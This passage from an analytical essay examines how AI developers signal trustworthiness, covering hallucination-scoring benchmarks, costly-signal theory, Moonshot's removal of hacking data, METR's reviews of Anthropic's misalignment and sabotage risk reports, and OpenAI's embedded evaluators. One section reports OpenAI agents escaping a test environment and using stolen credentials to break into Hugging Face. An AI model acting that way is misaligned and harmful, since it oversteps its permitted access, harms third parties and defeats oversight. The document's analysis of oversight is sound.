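The clearest change came in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test whose main score counts wrong answers against a model. The leading models scored barely above zero, meaning they gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude models led on this score because they hallucinated less, while Grok 4 had the most right answers. Developers can therefore now advertise a model's restraint in answering as an achievement.

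OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding tests is not enough and that the scoring of the main ones must change. OpenAI would benefit from this change because its more cautious models would score better. But the argument is sound if customers and developers focus mostly on the tests that reward guessing.

### Why customers choose a model

A business that loses money when an agent is wrong should consider the agent's wrong answers as well as its right ones. In the SimpleQA results without the remedy, choosing Claude Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 means giving up 12 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 14 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.86 times as much harm as a right one does good. Kalai and colleagues did not design their test to rank the models, and newer ones have since replaced all four, but the example shows how a model that makes fewer errors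 could win business from one that gives more right answers.

Sales figures alone would rarely reveal this preference. Gemini 3 Pro gave both the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones, so a company that bought it might have valued its knowledge, its reliability or both. The most capable models may also be the most trusted, and models differ in price, speed and fit with a company's existing software. Surveys have a similar weakness, because a manager who calls a model "reliable" may mean that it rarely invents facts or just that it usually gets the job done.

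The experiments on flattery avoid this problem by varying an AI's behaviour without changing the underlying model, but their participants were individuals, and businesses may choose differently. A company can test an agent on past cases where it already knows the right answer, which someone asking for advice about a quarrel can't do. But the manager who buys an agent may never see the mistakes that customers or junior staff have to deal with. A fairer test would be to offer companies two versions of one model at the same price, one that guesses when unsure and one that declines to answer, and record which they renew after several months.

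## AI developers: costly signals of trustworthiness

Few customers can run such a trial before they buy, so most depend on what a developer tells them about how it trains, tests and restricts its models. A dishonest developer can make the same statements as an honest one, so customers learn more from actions that would leave a dishonest developer worse off if it copied them.

### Four kinds of cost

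Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published the first full analysis of such acts in AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. Earlier that year, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had asked how hard it is to send a signal of good intentions without doing what the signal stands for. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner took four kinds of signal from the study of international relations:

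- **Tied hands.** The sender makes a public promise that will hurt it if it breaks its word, such as a pledge to test its models.
- **Sunk costs.** The sender pays at the start and cannot get the money back, for example by building a testing facility.
- **Instalment costs.** The sender commits itself to paying later, for example for continuing checks on its systems. The report counted Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot until a rival had released a similar product as a cost of this kind.
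- **Reducible costs.** The sender pays at the start but can recover the cost through its later conduct. A deposit that it gets back by keeping its promise works this way.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four kinds of costly signal to ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an untrustworthy state would willingly incur sunk and instalment costs, because these are the same whether or not it later breaks its promise, and because it has more to gain from being trusted than a trustworthy one does.

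The same is true of firms in the delegation game, where a customer's trust is worth 4 to an honest firm and 6 to a dishonest one:

| Signal | Honest firm's net gain | Dishonest firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 3, now or in instalments | 1 | 3 |
| Pay 5, now or in instalments | −1 | 1 |
| Lose 10 if caught breaking a promise, with an 80% chance of being caught | 4 | −2 |
| The same, with a 50% chance of being caught | 4 | 1 |

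A large expense could be a bad sign, because only the dishonest firm would pay 5. But spending can show good faith if a dishonest firm would have less time to earn the money back, as Klein and Leffler argued about advertising. A promise to pay a penalty if caught deceiving costs an honest firm nothing, and it deters a dishonest one if the chance of being caught is above 60 per cent. A deposit works the same way, but somebody else already holds the money, so the firm can't avoid paying.

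Continuing checks, CSET's example of an instalment cost, can also deter a dishonest firm. The deterrent is the risk that inspectors will find evidence of dishonesty, rather than the expense of inspections.

Patell and Guest add two problems that also apply to AI developers. New leaders may not share the aims of those who made a promise. The gain from breaking it may also grow until it outweighs the penalty, which is a real possibility for firms whose models become more valuable every year.

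### Moonshot's weaker hacker

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot was about to publish the weights, after which it could no longer control how people used the model.

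Moonshot seems to have given up little that most customers pay for. Kimi's launch post reports a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2). A developer that cared only about sales could have curbed its model's hacking ability too, especially given the growing public fear of AI-powered hacking described in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The new model was also far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent.

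Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights were public. The company published the weights on 4 November, as promised. Outsiders can now test whether the released model scores 81 per cent, but they would need a version trained with the hacking material to confirm the 90.5 per cent. They can also train the released model further and perhaps restore some of the lost skill.

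The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reported in December that the model led all open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index. Removing the material therefore did not stop Moonshot from competing, but the ranking doesn't show that any customer chose the model because of the removal.

### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

A developer can also let outsiders examine its safety claims. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk very low that the company's models might act against its intentions, which researchers call misalignment. They also released an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations.

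Anthropic has continued to publish such reports, and METR has often criticised them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the next report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their agreement that the risk was low is therefore little evidence about whether Anthropic's training and safeguards work.

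Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove parts of it. It did neither, although METR made minor wording changes in response to its comments. An unfavourable review that the developer could have blocked is better evidence of good faith than a favourable one, because a developer with something to hide would allow only favourable reviews. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer with a veto has blocked other reviews.

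Anthropic has since given up some of this control. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

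On 5 November METR published two assessments that drew on far more private data than the October review. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

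Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they shouldn't, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic now has some reason not to withdraw METR's access, because doing so would be embarrassing, but this is a much weaker safeguard than a legal right of inspection.

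### OpenAI's dismissals and its outside assessors

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the audit. Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

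OpenAI then dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two sides' differing accounts.

OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not published the specific reasons.

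Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

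Nobody outside the company can settle this from what the two sides have published. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the remaining staff may now be more cautious with outside auditors, who are less likely to find problems if staff tell them less.

In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its models from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these arrangements, in which six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees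 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that this is much less than Altman promised. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the Apollo team, for example, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The critics also say no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

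A clean review is stronger evidence of trustworthiness when reviewers have wide access. Suppose half of all developers have a serious hidden problem, and reviewers never report one that isn't there. If reviewers with wide access find 80 per cent of the problems, a clean review lowers the chance of a hidden problem from 50 to 17 per cent. If narrow access lets them find only 20 per cent, a clean review lowers it only to 44 per cent, and a dishonest developer would risk little by inviting them in.

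### Promises kept, revised and dropped

Doubts about OpenAI's promises predate its retreat from employee-like access. Senator Schatz's office (2024) released a letter asking whether the company still planned to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, as it had pledged. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly.

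Anthropic's record is also mixed. In 2023 it pledged not to train more dangerous models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping training would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

| Developer | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train only with adequate safeguards guaranteed in advance | Dropped in February 2026 |
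| Anthropic | Give evaluators employee-like access | Began in October 2026, with six METR staff |
| OpenAI | Keep to its safety requirements | Since April 2025, may relax them if a rival is less careful |
| OpenAI | Give evaluators employee-like access | Narrower programme announced in November 2026 |

Anthropic kept the promise that let it keep training and selling models, but dropped the one that might have forced it to stop while rivals continued. This fits Hendrycks's argument that competition weakens restraint. Both firms announced their changes publicly, so customers could take them into account. However, a promise that lapses when rivals behave badly gives the least protection when competition is strongest.

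Developers may also have good reasons to revise a policy, since they wrote the early ones before anyone knew how to measure the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to the rules on redaction and review. However, limits don't bind a developer tightly if it sets them itself and can move them as its models approach them. They would bind it more firmly if somebody else had to approve the changes.

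### Refusing the US Defense Department

Anthropic faced a much more expensive test in early 2026. The US Defense Department had awarded it and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million, which Patell and Guest cite as evidence of the government's interest in military AI. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused.

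The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) traces the dispute partly to a technical disagreement about how to deal with unreliable or misaligned models in military use.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The department then applied the supply-chain label, which also threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

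Anthropic sued and won a partial victory. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the label, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. Her order did not require the department to keep buying from Anthropic. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend another designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

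In June the government broadened the policy by issuing a national security directive. It told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the dispute. *Three labs with a plan and a memorandum* interpreted it as an attempt to exclude Anthropic permanently.

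The full cost is uncertain. Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but the company was asking for an injunction, which gave it a reason to emphasise its losses.

The gains are even harder to measure. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend. The timing suggests that many people were reacting to the dispute, but downloading a free app is a small commitment. In April Anthropic announced that the number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. That growth probably owed much to Anthropic's popular coding tools, and existing customers could have passed $1 million just by using them more.

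The refusal therefore cost Anthropic government business, but it is not clear whether the company benefited overall. To the Defense Department, the limits made Claude a worse product. The people whom the limits protected, such as those the government might have put under surveillance, did not choose the supplier. Consumers, employees and other businesses could reward the refusal, but only if they learned about it from the news, and most disputes over contract terms are never reported.

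The refusal was a hard signal to fake. Anthropic knew about the threatened penalty in advance, and anyone could see whether it gave in. A company that had adopted the limits only for publicity would have had a strong reason to drop them, unless it expected the publicity to be worth more than the lost business. But the refusal is evidence only that Anthropic will defend limits on how customers use Claude, not that Claude tells those customers the truth.

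### Safety as marketing

Sceptics suspect that developers use such acts to advertise. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it only to selected partners. It also published a 244-page document about the model, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave up sales by waiting, but it also announced that it had built a model too powerful to release. It later released Claude Fable 5, a version it considered safe for the public.

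Others think developers want to shape regulation in their own favour. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A year later, somebody leaked an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the bill was not clearly better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also credits Anthropic with taking some bold stands that substantially hurt its own interests.

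Anthropic's defenders can reply that a signal doesn't need an unselfish motive. In the trade-off account of honesty, a trustworthy sender may even profit from a signal, provided that an untrustworthy one would lose by sending it. A developer with a weak model could pretend to be withholding a dangerous one, but not if it had to let partners test the model, as Anthropic did. Inviting critical reviewers may bring a developer good publicity, but it is riskier for a developer with worse secrets.

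The same reasoning applies to lobbying. A law that imposes penalties on the developer that proposed it binds that developer more firmly than a voluntary policy, because the developer can't repeal it alone. This is true even if the law also hurts smaller rivals. But a bill that replaces stricter state laws loosens the limits on its sponsor, so a dishonest developer would have good reason to support it.
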